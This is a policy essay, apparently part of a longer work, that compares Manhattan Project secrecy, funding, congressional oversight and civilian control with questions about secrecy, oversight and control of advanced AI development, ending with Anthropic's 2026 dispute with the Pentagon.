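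The government has applied the doctrine less strictly than that. In 1954 Congress loosened the rules because private companies needed reactor data to build power plants. Since 1998 the Department of Energy has been able to treat privately produced information as Restricted Data only if the secretary or deputy secretary personally decides so in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

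### The *Progressive* case

For decades, private parties backed down when the Commission objected. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, was the first to refuse and end up in court.

*The Progressive* magazine commissioned a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, to write about secrecy in weapons production. Using public sources, he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. The Energy Department called his account Restricted Data. On March 9, 1979, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from revealing any Restricted Data in the article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It ..." (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, 1979). Later that month he granted a preliminary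 injunction, which was to last until the case ended.

The judge heard some of the evidence in private. Morland and the editors could have attended if they had accepted security clearances, but they refused because the clearances would have limited what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers attended without them and could not tell them what was said.

While the magazine was appealing, essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. The government then dropped its suit, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* published the article. Quist knows of no other case in which the government has sued to stop a private party from revealing Restricted Data, so no higher court has decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

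Judge Warren's order is therefore the only precedent, and a weak one. A trial judge issued it as a temporary measure, eight years after the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The order also protected the information for only about six months, because other people could work it out from the same public sources.

### What nuclear secrecy achieved

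Secrecy kept the American public uninformed, but it did much less against foreign governments. Wellerstein attributes the Axis powers' ignorance mostly to poor intelligence work in the United States, where they missed several prominent leaks. The Soviet Union had much better spies. John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary, sent Moscow a summary of the British committee's bomb report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists saw it. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, described the implosion bomb in detail, and George Koval worked at Oak Ridge as a radiation officer. By one Soviet estimate, the spies delivered 10,000 typewritten pages.

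Compartments could not keep the implosion design from people whose job was to work on it. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing in journals, and concluded from this secrecy that the United States must be working on a bomb. In Ord's view, one of the project's most important secrets was that a bomb could be built at all, since no government wanted to spend a fortune on something that might be impossible. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed this to everyone, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its program.

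Historians often estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb program by one to two years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the Trinity test, so perfect secrecy might have extended the American monopoly to five or six years.

Fissile material was a bigger obstacle for the Soviets than secrecy. By 1943 they had learned from their spies that a reactor running on natural uranium would make plutonium, but they had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, and a graphite reactor needed about 50. Igor Kurchatov, who led their program, thought the uranium they seized in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, which would be at least half as much time as all their spying saved.

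Other countries' experience supports this. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964, although anyone had been able to buy the Smyth Report since 1945. Money and politics delayed these countries too, but however much they knew, each had to build its own version of Oak Ridge or Hanford.

The United States and Britain tried to keep uranium scarce, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. This could only delay other countries, because lower-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolize. Secrecy probably helped most where it protected cheaper ways to make fissile material, since a cheap centrifuge would have done more to spread the bomb than another explanation of how bombs work. In the 1960s, four companies stopped their private research on uranium centrifuges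 at the Atomic Energy Commission's request.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AI researchers published most of their basic ideas before anyone thought to keep them secret. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer design, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. People also carry unpublished ideas between companies, whereas physicists at Los Alamos could not leave for a rival laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

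Open-weight models give a rough idea of how fast AI capabilities spread. For each one, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The time lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

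Some of the estimates collected on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page are longer.

| Source and date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking and cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
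| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compared scores on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not, so public tests may make open models look better than they are. Raschka's figure of 93 days is therefore probably near the low end. All these figures leave out unreleased models.

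Even ten months is short next to the four years the Soviet Union needed. But a short gap does not prove that secrets have leaked. Competitors can make the same discovery independently, hire people who already know it, or train a model on a better model's answers (distillation). A new model also shows competitors that its abilities are achievable, as Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its reasoning model o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, within months. Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind the frontier when it was released.

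### Methods, know-how, weights and chips

General methods, such as the transformer or rewarding a model for correct answers, have been published all over the world, and no law can make them secret again. The physics of fission was in much the same position after April 1939. Breit's committee could still catch important new results because only a few dozen people were likely to produce them. AI has many thousands of researchers, in universities and companies on several continents, so a similar committee would miss a great deal.

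Unpublished training know-how is the closest match to the nuclear secrets that mattered. It includes which data to use, in what order, and which expensive experiments failed. The Manhattan Project had to develop similar know-how to make K-25's barriers. Even companies that give their models away tend to keep this knowledge secret. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Know-how that makes training cheaper may deserve the most protection because, like centrifuge research, it lets a rival do more with fewer scarce materials.

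Model weights have no good nuclear counterpart. After a theft, the owner still has the original and the thief can make unlimited copies. In one way weights are easier to guard than a bomb design. Fuchs could memorize the principles of implosion, but nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, so a thief has to move a very large file out of a building or across a network that the company can monitor. Companies can also sell the use of a model without handing over its weights, but competitors can then train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. The Atomic Energy Commission's customers had no comparable way to learn how to build a bomb.

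Chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. They are physical and scarce, and a few companies control the supply. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company dominates their production, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But AI Frontiers argues that chips are a weaker point of control than plutonium. Smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

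The contrast with uranium is slightly overstated, since the wartime hold on ore was also temporary. A more important difference is that a country with a bomb design still needs fissile material for every bomb, whereas a country that has obtained a model's weights needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it. Controls on chips can therefore slow a rival's training, but they do little to stop it from running a model whose weights it already has. Moonshot is three months behind the frontier despite American limits on chip exports to China, which suggests that the limits have had only a modest effect on training, though nobody knows how close the company would be without them.

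### Would stricter secrecy be worth it?

A few months' delay can be valuable, especially if AI is about to speed up AI research. Delay also gives people more time to defend themselves against AI. For example, the developers of the Firefox browser publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. If models with this ability stay closed for an extra six months, software makers have that much longer to find their flaws and change how they publish repairs.

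Protecting weights from thieves also does little harm to free speech or scientific progress, because the companies do not want to publish them anyway. A government could pay for better security at data centers or require it in a contract.

Stricter secrecy would delay rivals by an uncertain amount. Ord expects that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose key ideas to rivals within roughly two months to two years. He bases this estimate on the Soviet case, in which sympathy for communism produced unusually many willing spies, but a large salary from a competitor may be nearly as effective at drawing out secrets. The leading developer would therefore be unwise to postpone safety research in the belief that its lead will leave time for it later.

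Secrecy about general methods would do much more harm. An American law would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, so American researchers would lose access to each other's work while Chinese companies kept releasing models. Keeping teams in a national project from sharing information would slow it down, as it slowed the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, and outside researchers could no longer check a company's claims about its models. Enrico Fermi warned in 1945 that the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was free. AI companies have more reason to worry about this than he did, because they rely on universities for a steady supply of ideas and graduates.

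A born-secret rule for AI would also be very hard to write. In 1946 most people who knew how to build a bomb had worked for the government and already agreed to keep the work secret. A law that covered "all data concerning" the training of advanced AI would apply to lecture notes, textbooks and a graduate student's new idea. Congress could try to restrict only technical details and leave basic science free, but McMahon tried that for nuclear physics and failed. The distinction is even less clear in AI, since a new training method may be a page of mathematics and a few lines of code.

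Someone would soon challenge such a law under the First Amendment, and the *Progressive* case gives the government little to rely on. The government would probably have its best chance against a company about to release something narrow and plainly dangerous, and its worst against a professor with a paper on efficient training. Publishing weights falls in between, and courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects it. Congress and the administration have not yet made them decide. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

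Secrecy can also mislead the people who rely on it. According to Wellerstein, American policy after the war was based on the belief that there was a single atomic "secret" and the country could keep its monopoly for a long time. Officials who believed the same about an AI model's secured weights would have much less time to discover their mistake.

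## Could an AGI project be hidden from Congress, as the bomb was?

The Manhattan Project kept the bomb secret from Congress much more successfully than from Stalin. Nearly all members voted to fund the project without knowing what the money was for, and officials turned away those who asked. A government running an AGI project might want the same secrecy, either to keep its plans from China or to avoid an argument at home.

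### How Roosevelt found the money

The federal government first funded fission research in February 1940, with $6,000, according to Gosling. Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds, which he could spend without explaining the spending to Congress. By December 1942 the Army engineers could also use $85 million of their construction money, but Vannevar Bush told the president that the full program would cost $400 million.

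Bush advised Roosevelt to ask Congress in the spring for the other $315 million, to be spent at the president's discretion. He wrote that having to defend the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (quoted in Wellerstein 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). Bush's other correspondence shows that he also had a worry unrelated to German spies, which was that no committee would believe the bomb was a worthwhile gamble and not science fiction. Wellerstein (2012) argues in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* that the project needed secrecy partly because it could not have survived real scrutiny.

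Groves later explained that the War Department at first gave him money it already had, whenever he needed it (quoted in Pry, 2010, *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*). Most of the money before July 1945 came from two budget headings, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". By the Congressional Research Service's figures, the project took about 1% of federal spending in its most expensive year, so it was fairly easy to hide in a wartime budget.

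### Truman's inquiry

The construction sites were harder to hide than the budget. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman was investigating defense spending and decided to visit Pasco, Washington, near the Hanford plutonium works. The War Department refused, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded Truman to postpone the inquiry until the war was over.

In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that Truman's committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" project in Washington State. News agencies picked up the story before the Office of Censorship got it withdrawn, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Truman found out roughly what the project was for and told a constituent, which gives some support to Bush's fear of leaks. He received no proper briefing even as vice president, and Stimson told him about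 the bomb only after Roosevelt died in April 1945.

### The briefing of February 1944

By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and officials decided they had to ask Congress. On February 18, Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the leaders of both parties in the House at Rayburn's office. In June, Stimson and Bush told four senators, bringing the total to seven lawmakers.

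Rayburn and his colleagues promised the money and worked out how to hide it. The War Department told Rayburn in advance where each request would appear in the spending bill. He told the other two House leaders, and the three of them told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter, later read the floor debates on the 1944 bill and found that nobody had asked about the items. That bill listed the bomb money, some $800 million, under "expediting production", according to Statecraft's interview with Edmondson, *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

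The Congressional Research Service says the leaders handed over a "blank check". Its claim that they did so while "completely in the dark" is wrong, or at least exaggerated, because Bush had described the science and the weapon's likely power to them. But they couldn't check what he told them. One of the senators, Elmer Thomas, wrote in his memoir that he had never heard of fission before the meeting.

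### Engel's threat

Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had once asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars without saying why, and that the members asked only whether it would be enough. But in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members of Congress about the project's size, its cost and the refusal to tell them anything. He noted that it employed 120,000 people and that members kept hearing about it from their constituents, including rumors of great waste.

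The most persistent questioner was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee who paid for his own trips to inspect military sites. Patterson had already talked him out of one visit. On February 24, 1945, Patterson and Groves met Engel and two other Republicans on the committee. Patterson supervised the "Expediting Production" money, yet he told them he did not know what the project was. He also rebuked Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out what the War Department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

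Wellerstein writes that Engel threatened to raise the matter on the House floor. Stimson got him to back down by promising a visit to some of the project's sites. In May, Engel and four other members of the committee spent two days at Oak Ridge under Groves's guidance. They came back satisfied that the money had been well spent. According to Groves, they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson treats some of Groves's stories with caution.

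Pry argues from this history that Congress did have a role, since the project would have failed without the seven leaders. That is fair as far as funding goes, but the leaders gave the project political protection, and none of them audited it. Engel came closest to auditing it, and he had to threaten to make a public scene to get a guided tour.

### What secrecy hid

The seven leaders heard an estimate of the total cost, but most of Congress could not tell how far the project had exceeded its first budgets.

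| Date | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | Whole project, 1942 to 1944 | $148 million | Congressional Research Service |
| December 1942 | Whole project, by Bush's estimate | $400 million | Wellerstein |
| February 1945 | Spent so far | $1.2 billion | Patterson |
| End of 1946 | Spent in total | $2.19 billion | Pry |

The final cost was about 15 times the original estimate and more than five times Bush's. Patterson gave a House subcommittee the $1.2 billion figure in a closed session in February 1945. Bush had given his estimate in a secret letter, so the members probably did not know the cost had already tripled.

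The overrun came from new science and changing plans, which Groves said made proper budgeting impossible, rather than from secrecy. Public defense projects overrun badly too. Wellerstein cites a watchdog group's claim that it is not unusual for one to cost six times its first estimate. But when a public project's cost triples, its managers usually have to explain why, and someone can then ask whether it is still worth finishing, which no one in Congress asked about the bomb project.

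The lack of questions mattered more once the project's purpose changed. It began as insurance against a German bomb, an aim Wellerstein describes as deterrence. Officials gradually came to assume, mostly without discussion, that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and the target moved from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people considered wartime policy on the bomb. Some scientists in Chicago tried to open a debate near the end, but officials never took their proposals seriously.

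Engel's group toured Oak Ridge the month Germany surrendered. The visit dealt with wasteful spending, which Engel had been asking about. There is no sign that any of the five asked whether the country still needed a weapon it had begun out of fear of Germany. They might well have answered yes, since Americans were still dying in the war with Japan, but Congress as a whole never got to consider the question.

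### What could a government hide now?

A government-funded AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide in the budget. The share of the economy that the Manhattan Project used at its peak would now equal roughly $130 billion a year. All American intelligence programs cost about $106 billion in fiscal 2024, according to government totals.

The data centers would be hard to hide too. Satellite photographs and permits reveal the largest ones. Utilities have to plan years ahead for sites that use as much electricity as a city, and local residents often object to such sites. The technology companies that build most of these data centers report their capital spending every quarter, and AI firms that raise money from the public have to tell investors about their costs and risks.

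The purpose of such a visible project could still be hidden. Tens of thousands of people lived at Oak Ridge, and a newspaper described the plant at Hanford as one of the country's largest construction projects. People could see that the government was building something enormous, but not what it was for. A data center reveals even less about its purpose than a uranium plant. Its racks of chips look the same whether they are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running thousands of copies of an existing model on weapons research. Even a visitor with full access to the building would need to see the computer records to tell which.

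A model's capabilities are even easier to conceal. Until a firm releases a model, outsiders know only what the firm or its evaluators publish. Governments can also classify their own test results and withhold the names of agencies and companies with early access. This secrecy requires no new buildings and little money.

An AI project could be easier to hide from Congress than the bomb was, because it may not need a large appropriation. Stimson went to Rayburn because he needed $600 million. If private investors pay for the chips and data centers, a president could direct a good deal of AI work through agreements with firms. The Genesis Mission already relies heavily on tools and computing credits from technology companies. That program is public, but the same arrangement could support a secret one.

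### The secret testing framework

The administration's framework for testing AI models before release is a small example of what a government can keep secret. Trump ordered the framework in June 2026, and the White House said it had finished it by August 1. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

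Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, complained that they revealed very little. The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It still wanted the framework, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the "trusted partners" who would get early access, and the legal basis for all of this.

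On October 30 the government refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The government's letter listed 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

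Some of this secrecy is defensible. If the framework describes exactly how the National Security Agency tests a model's hacking ability, publishing it could help a developer train a model to pass, or show a foreign government what the agency looks for. It is much harder to justify hiding from the public which companies get early access, or what law allows the arrangement.

Officials have to tell the companies that do the work about a secret project, but they can delay telling Congress. DuPont's experts reviewed the bomb project's plutonium research in the fall of 1942, more than a year before Rayburn heard about it. Similarly, the largest AI companies have reportedly read the rules of a secret AI review framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

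The framework is also much less secret than the bomb was. Its existence is public, whereas censors in 1943 would have tried to stop newspapers from mentioning it at all. The government had to list the records it was withholding, and *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right have asked for the framework's release.

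### Would today's oversight work better?

Congress has better oversight tools than it had in 1942. Since the 1970s, each chamber has had an intelligence committee whose members can see secret programs. Congress now approves classified spending through secret annexes to its bills, so at least some members know what the money is for. Courts can review the government's refusal to release records, although they seldom overrule it on classified material.

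The law still allows a president to tell very few members of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances, the White House can limit notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders, one more than knew about the bomb. For the most sensitive military programs, the secretary of defense can limit briefings to the senior members of the relevant committees. People on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that a secret like the bomb would leak today because politicians want attention. She was less sure, since senior members of these committees tend to keep quiet. Pry thinks partisanship might make the trust needed for such secrecy impossible.

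Members of Congress can also choose not to know. In September 1951 Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the original atomic energy bill and led the committee that oversaw the program, called for an all-out increase in nuclear production. The next day he let officials brief him for the first time on how many weapons the country already had, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. His resolution also drew attention to the lack of an itemized record of military spending on atomic energy.

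Congressional leaders have not pushed hard on AI either. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats were still asking the White House about the framework in October. But they do not control the House, and Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). There is also no single committee clearly in charge of asking for the withheld records, because they came from offices responsible for cybersecurity, science policy, export controls and finance.

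A committee that did want to oversee an AGI project would need to ask about more than money. In 1945 Patterson expected a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads to satisfy Engel "for the time being". A similar breakdown for an AI project would give members little idea of what its models could do. They would learn more from the government's test results, a list of everyone with access to unreleased models, and a record of what those people used them for. They would also need their own technical staff, with security clearances, to judge whether the answers made sense.

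## Should soldiers, civilians or companies be in control?

In 1946, after ten months of argument over who should control atomic energy, Congress passed a law that took the bomb away from the Army. The law also created a permanent committee with its own experts and a legal right to know what the atomic program was doing. The government already owned the plants, the fissile material and the bombs, so the argument was about which part of the government should control them. By contrast, companies own the leading AI models, and in 2026 one company went to court against the Pentagon over how the military could use its technology.

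### The War Department's bill

During the war, officials expected a largely civilian commission to take over the project afterward. According to the Department of Energy, Groves planned only to keep the plants and their staff in good order until then. War Department lawyers Kenneth Royall and William Marbury drafted a bill that would have let experts run atomic energy with little political interference. Nine part-time commissioners would oversee a full-time administrator and deputy, and the president would have only limited power to remove the commissioners. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on October 3, 1945, with Truman's support.

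May's committee held one day of hearings. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that only sweeping government powers could prevent misuse of atomic energy. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer also found the bill acceptable, as Fehner and Gosling recount, but many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. Szilard and others called the one-day hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

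The scientists complained that military officers could fill the two full-time posts and would then probably dominate the part-time commissioners. They also objected that harsh penalties for revealing information might keep young scientists out of the field. A petition from Chicago and Oak Ridge added that the new agency would answer to nobody, because its own security rules could hide its actions from critics. That last complaint would apply just as well to a secretive civilian agency or a private company.

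The scientists formed a federation, opened a Washington office with one secretary, and lobbied Congress. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large labor federation supported them. May agreed to a second day of hearings, and by the end of November Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill, according to the American Physical Society.

### McMahon's bill and the spy scandal

On December 20, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a competing bill that called for five full-time commissioners and excluded serving officers. He presented this as a choice between civilian and military control, which was good politics but not quite fair, since the May-Johnson bill also provided for a mainly civilian commission. Groves particularly disliked McMahon's plan to leave the bombs themselves in civilian custody.

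The spy scandal nearly changed the outcome. Legion Magazine's *Agents of influence* describes how Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher officer, left his embassy in Ottawa in September 1945 with secret files under his clothes. The news broke only in February 1946, while senators were working on McMahon's bill. Groves told them in a closed session that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project. The senators rewrote the bill's section on sharing information, which became the basis for Restricted Data. They also came under pressure to give the military more power.

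Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a compromise in which a Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives would advise the commission but have no vote on its decisions. The commission would have to consult the committee and keep it informed about anything with a military use. If the committee objected to a decision, the secretary of war or of the navy could appeal to the president, whose ruling would be final. The House passed a version that put one military representative on the commission itself, but it gave way in negotiations with the Senate, Time reported. Truman signed the bill on August 1, 1946.

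### What the Act created

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. The Commission took over the Manhattan Project's property on January 1, 1947. It became the owner of all fissile material in the country and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. If a private laboratory lawfully produced plutonium, the Commission would own it and the laboratory would receive compensation.

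Companies could still run the plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract any work without permission. The rules for commercial uses were stricter. Before licensing a use, the Commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. The president then had to send the report to Congress, which had 90 days in session to act. Federal law requires nothing similar before a company releases an AI model.

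The new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five in each group could belong to the same party. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee could hire experts and force witnesses to testify, and all bills on atomic energy went to it. During the war, seven lawmakers had received a briefing and had no way to check it.

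The president kept the most important powers. Each year he decided how much fissile material the Commission would make and whether it could build bombs. He could also order it to hand weapons over to the armed forces.

### How civilian was it in practice?

Truman used that last power sparingly. His administration feared that officers might use the bomb too soon, so the Commission kept almost the whole stockpile. From Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly every weapon, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an online entry that Wellerstein began. Congress did not have to change the law, because the Act had always let the president transfer custody of the bombs from the civilian Commission to the military.

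Officers with custody of the bombs still needed authority from the president to drop them. Congress had spent ten months deciding who should own the bomb, but the 1946 Act deals only with making and holding weapons. It does not establish who can use them, although people often cite it as the source of the president's authority over nuclear use.

Civilian control determined who was responsible for the nuclear arsenal, but it did not keep the arsenal small. Some of the scientists were soon disappointed with the Commission. In 1948 Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, wrote an angry letter to the chairman, David Lilienthal. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, he accused the Commission of being afraid to offend "ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces". One letter from a combative critic is weak evidence,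 but the Act did make defense the Commission's "paramount objective", and few of the civilians in charge resisted it. By 1951 McMahon himself was demanding an all-out increase in nuclear production.

Military needs also shaped civilian nuclear power. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* points out that the most common type of power reactor began as an engine for submarines, where compactness matters far more than cost. America's first nuclear power station used a reactor originally meant for an aircraft carrier that the government canceled. The article argues that without the war, commercial reactors would have come later but spread further. Nobody can test that claim, as its author more or less admits. The reactors' history is better evidence, and it suggests that a technology's first big customer can matter more than whether the agency in charge is civilian.

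### NASA and the case for Apollo

Eisenhower faced a similar choice after Sputnik, when both the Army and the Air Force wanted to lead in space. He chose a civilian agency, and Congress created NASA in July 1958 from an older aeronautics research body. The Defense Department kept the space work that was mainly for weapons and defense. The country therefore had a televised civilian space program and a second program that included secret spy satellites.

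NASA was less separate from the military than its legal status as a civilian agency suggests. The team that designed the Saturn rockets came from the Army, an Air Force general directed the Apollo program from late 1964 to 1969, and ten of the twelve men who walked on the Moon were serving officers. But NASA's civilian leaders answered for the program in public, and any failure would be visible to the whole world.

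That openness is the main reason Chessen and Martell want any national AGI project to follow Apollo. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen, a former diplomat, works on the geopolitics of AGI at RAND. They argue that people adopt technology only when they trust it, and that a secret military project would be the surest way to make Americans suspicious of AI. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it because of its link to nuclear weapons and a fear of invisible radiation.

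Second, they argue that the winner will be the country that applies AGI most widely, rather than the one that invents it, because they expect AGI to be useful in so many fields. They would set up offices to help small businesses adopt AI, modeled on those that taught farmers new methods. Their program would also pay for safety research, better data, power plants, and uses of AI in schools and health care. As an example of how Apollo helped ordinary people, they cite Martell's mother, who earned a mathematics degree in 1962 through a scholarship connected with Apollo.

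They also doubt that the United States would win a Manhattan-style race with China. Such a race would depend on building data centers and power stations quickly, and China is very good at that. It planned to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

### Does Apollo support the case?

The trust argument is right about secrecy but less convincing about civilian control. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge when Americans came to distrust nuclear power, was a civilian agency, but it built bombs and kept most of its work secret. If Chessen and Martell are right about the cause of the distrust, an AGI project should copy NASA's openness and peaceful purpose, and would gain little from a civilian director alone.

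Apollo is an awkward model for their hopes about China. They want to present AGI as "a peaceful, scientific endeavor" to avoid a militarized race, but Apollo was itself a move in the Cold War. In November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's administrator that he was "not that interested in space" and that the point was to beat the Soviet Union. Running Apollo as a public, civilian program did not prevent a race, but it made the race safer because an astronaut on the Moon did not threaten the Soviet Union.

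An AGI project could not offer the same reassurance, because its models would have military uses whichever agency paid for them. Chinese officials would judge the project by what its models could do, and would notice that Chessen and Martell also recommend it as a way to achieve American "AI dominance". Openness might still help a little, because Chinese officials would have less reason to assume the worst if they could see roughly how far the Americans had got.

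The program that Chessen and Martell describe is also much broader than Apollo. NASA involved schools and hundreds of companies, but it had to achieve one landing by a set date. Spreading AI through the economy has no such end point, and managers would have the same trouble choosing priorities as the leaders of the War on Cancer. This weakens the comparison more than the policy, since the offices for small businesses could be a good idea even though they don't resemble a Moon landing.

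Others favor a larger role for soldiers. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits the wartime Army with building and guarding the secret cities and creating the conditions in which scientists could work. It suggests the Army could do something similar for AI. The history is sound, but AI companies already build their own data centers and have enough places to work. The Army's experience in keeping out spies would be more useful to them than its engineers, and a company could get help with that without putting a general in charge.

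### When the owner is a company

In 1946 no company could dispute the government's right to decide how to use the bomb. DuPont had insisted on running the work at Hanford its own way, but it had no say in what the Army did with the plutonium. Anthropic, by contrast, tried to keep a say in how the Pentagon used the company's Claude models.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. The company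 refused on February 26. Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on March 3, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost by two votes to one on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in the department's systems was a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. In August, a federal court in California had ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law.

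On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, partly because the decision conflicts with the California one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that a company is hostile. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

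The Pentagon has a good argument that it should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management, and an army cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that may object halfway through a war. Most people would not want an aircraft manufacturer choosing which missions its planes may fly. But a company is normally free to turn down a contract it dislikes, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model. It went further and barred its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon systems. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that other firms now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

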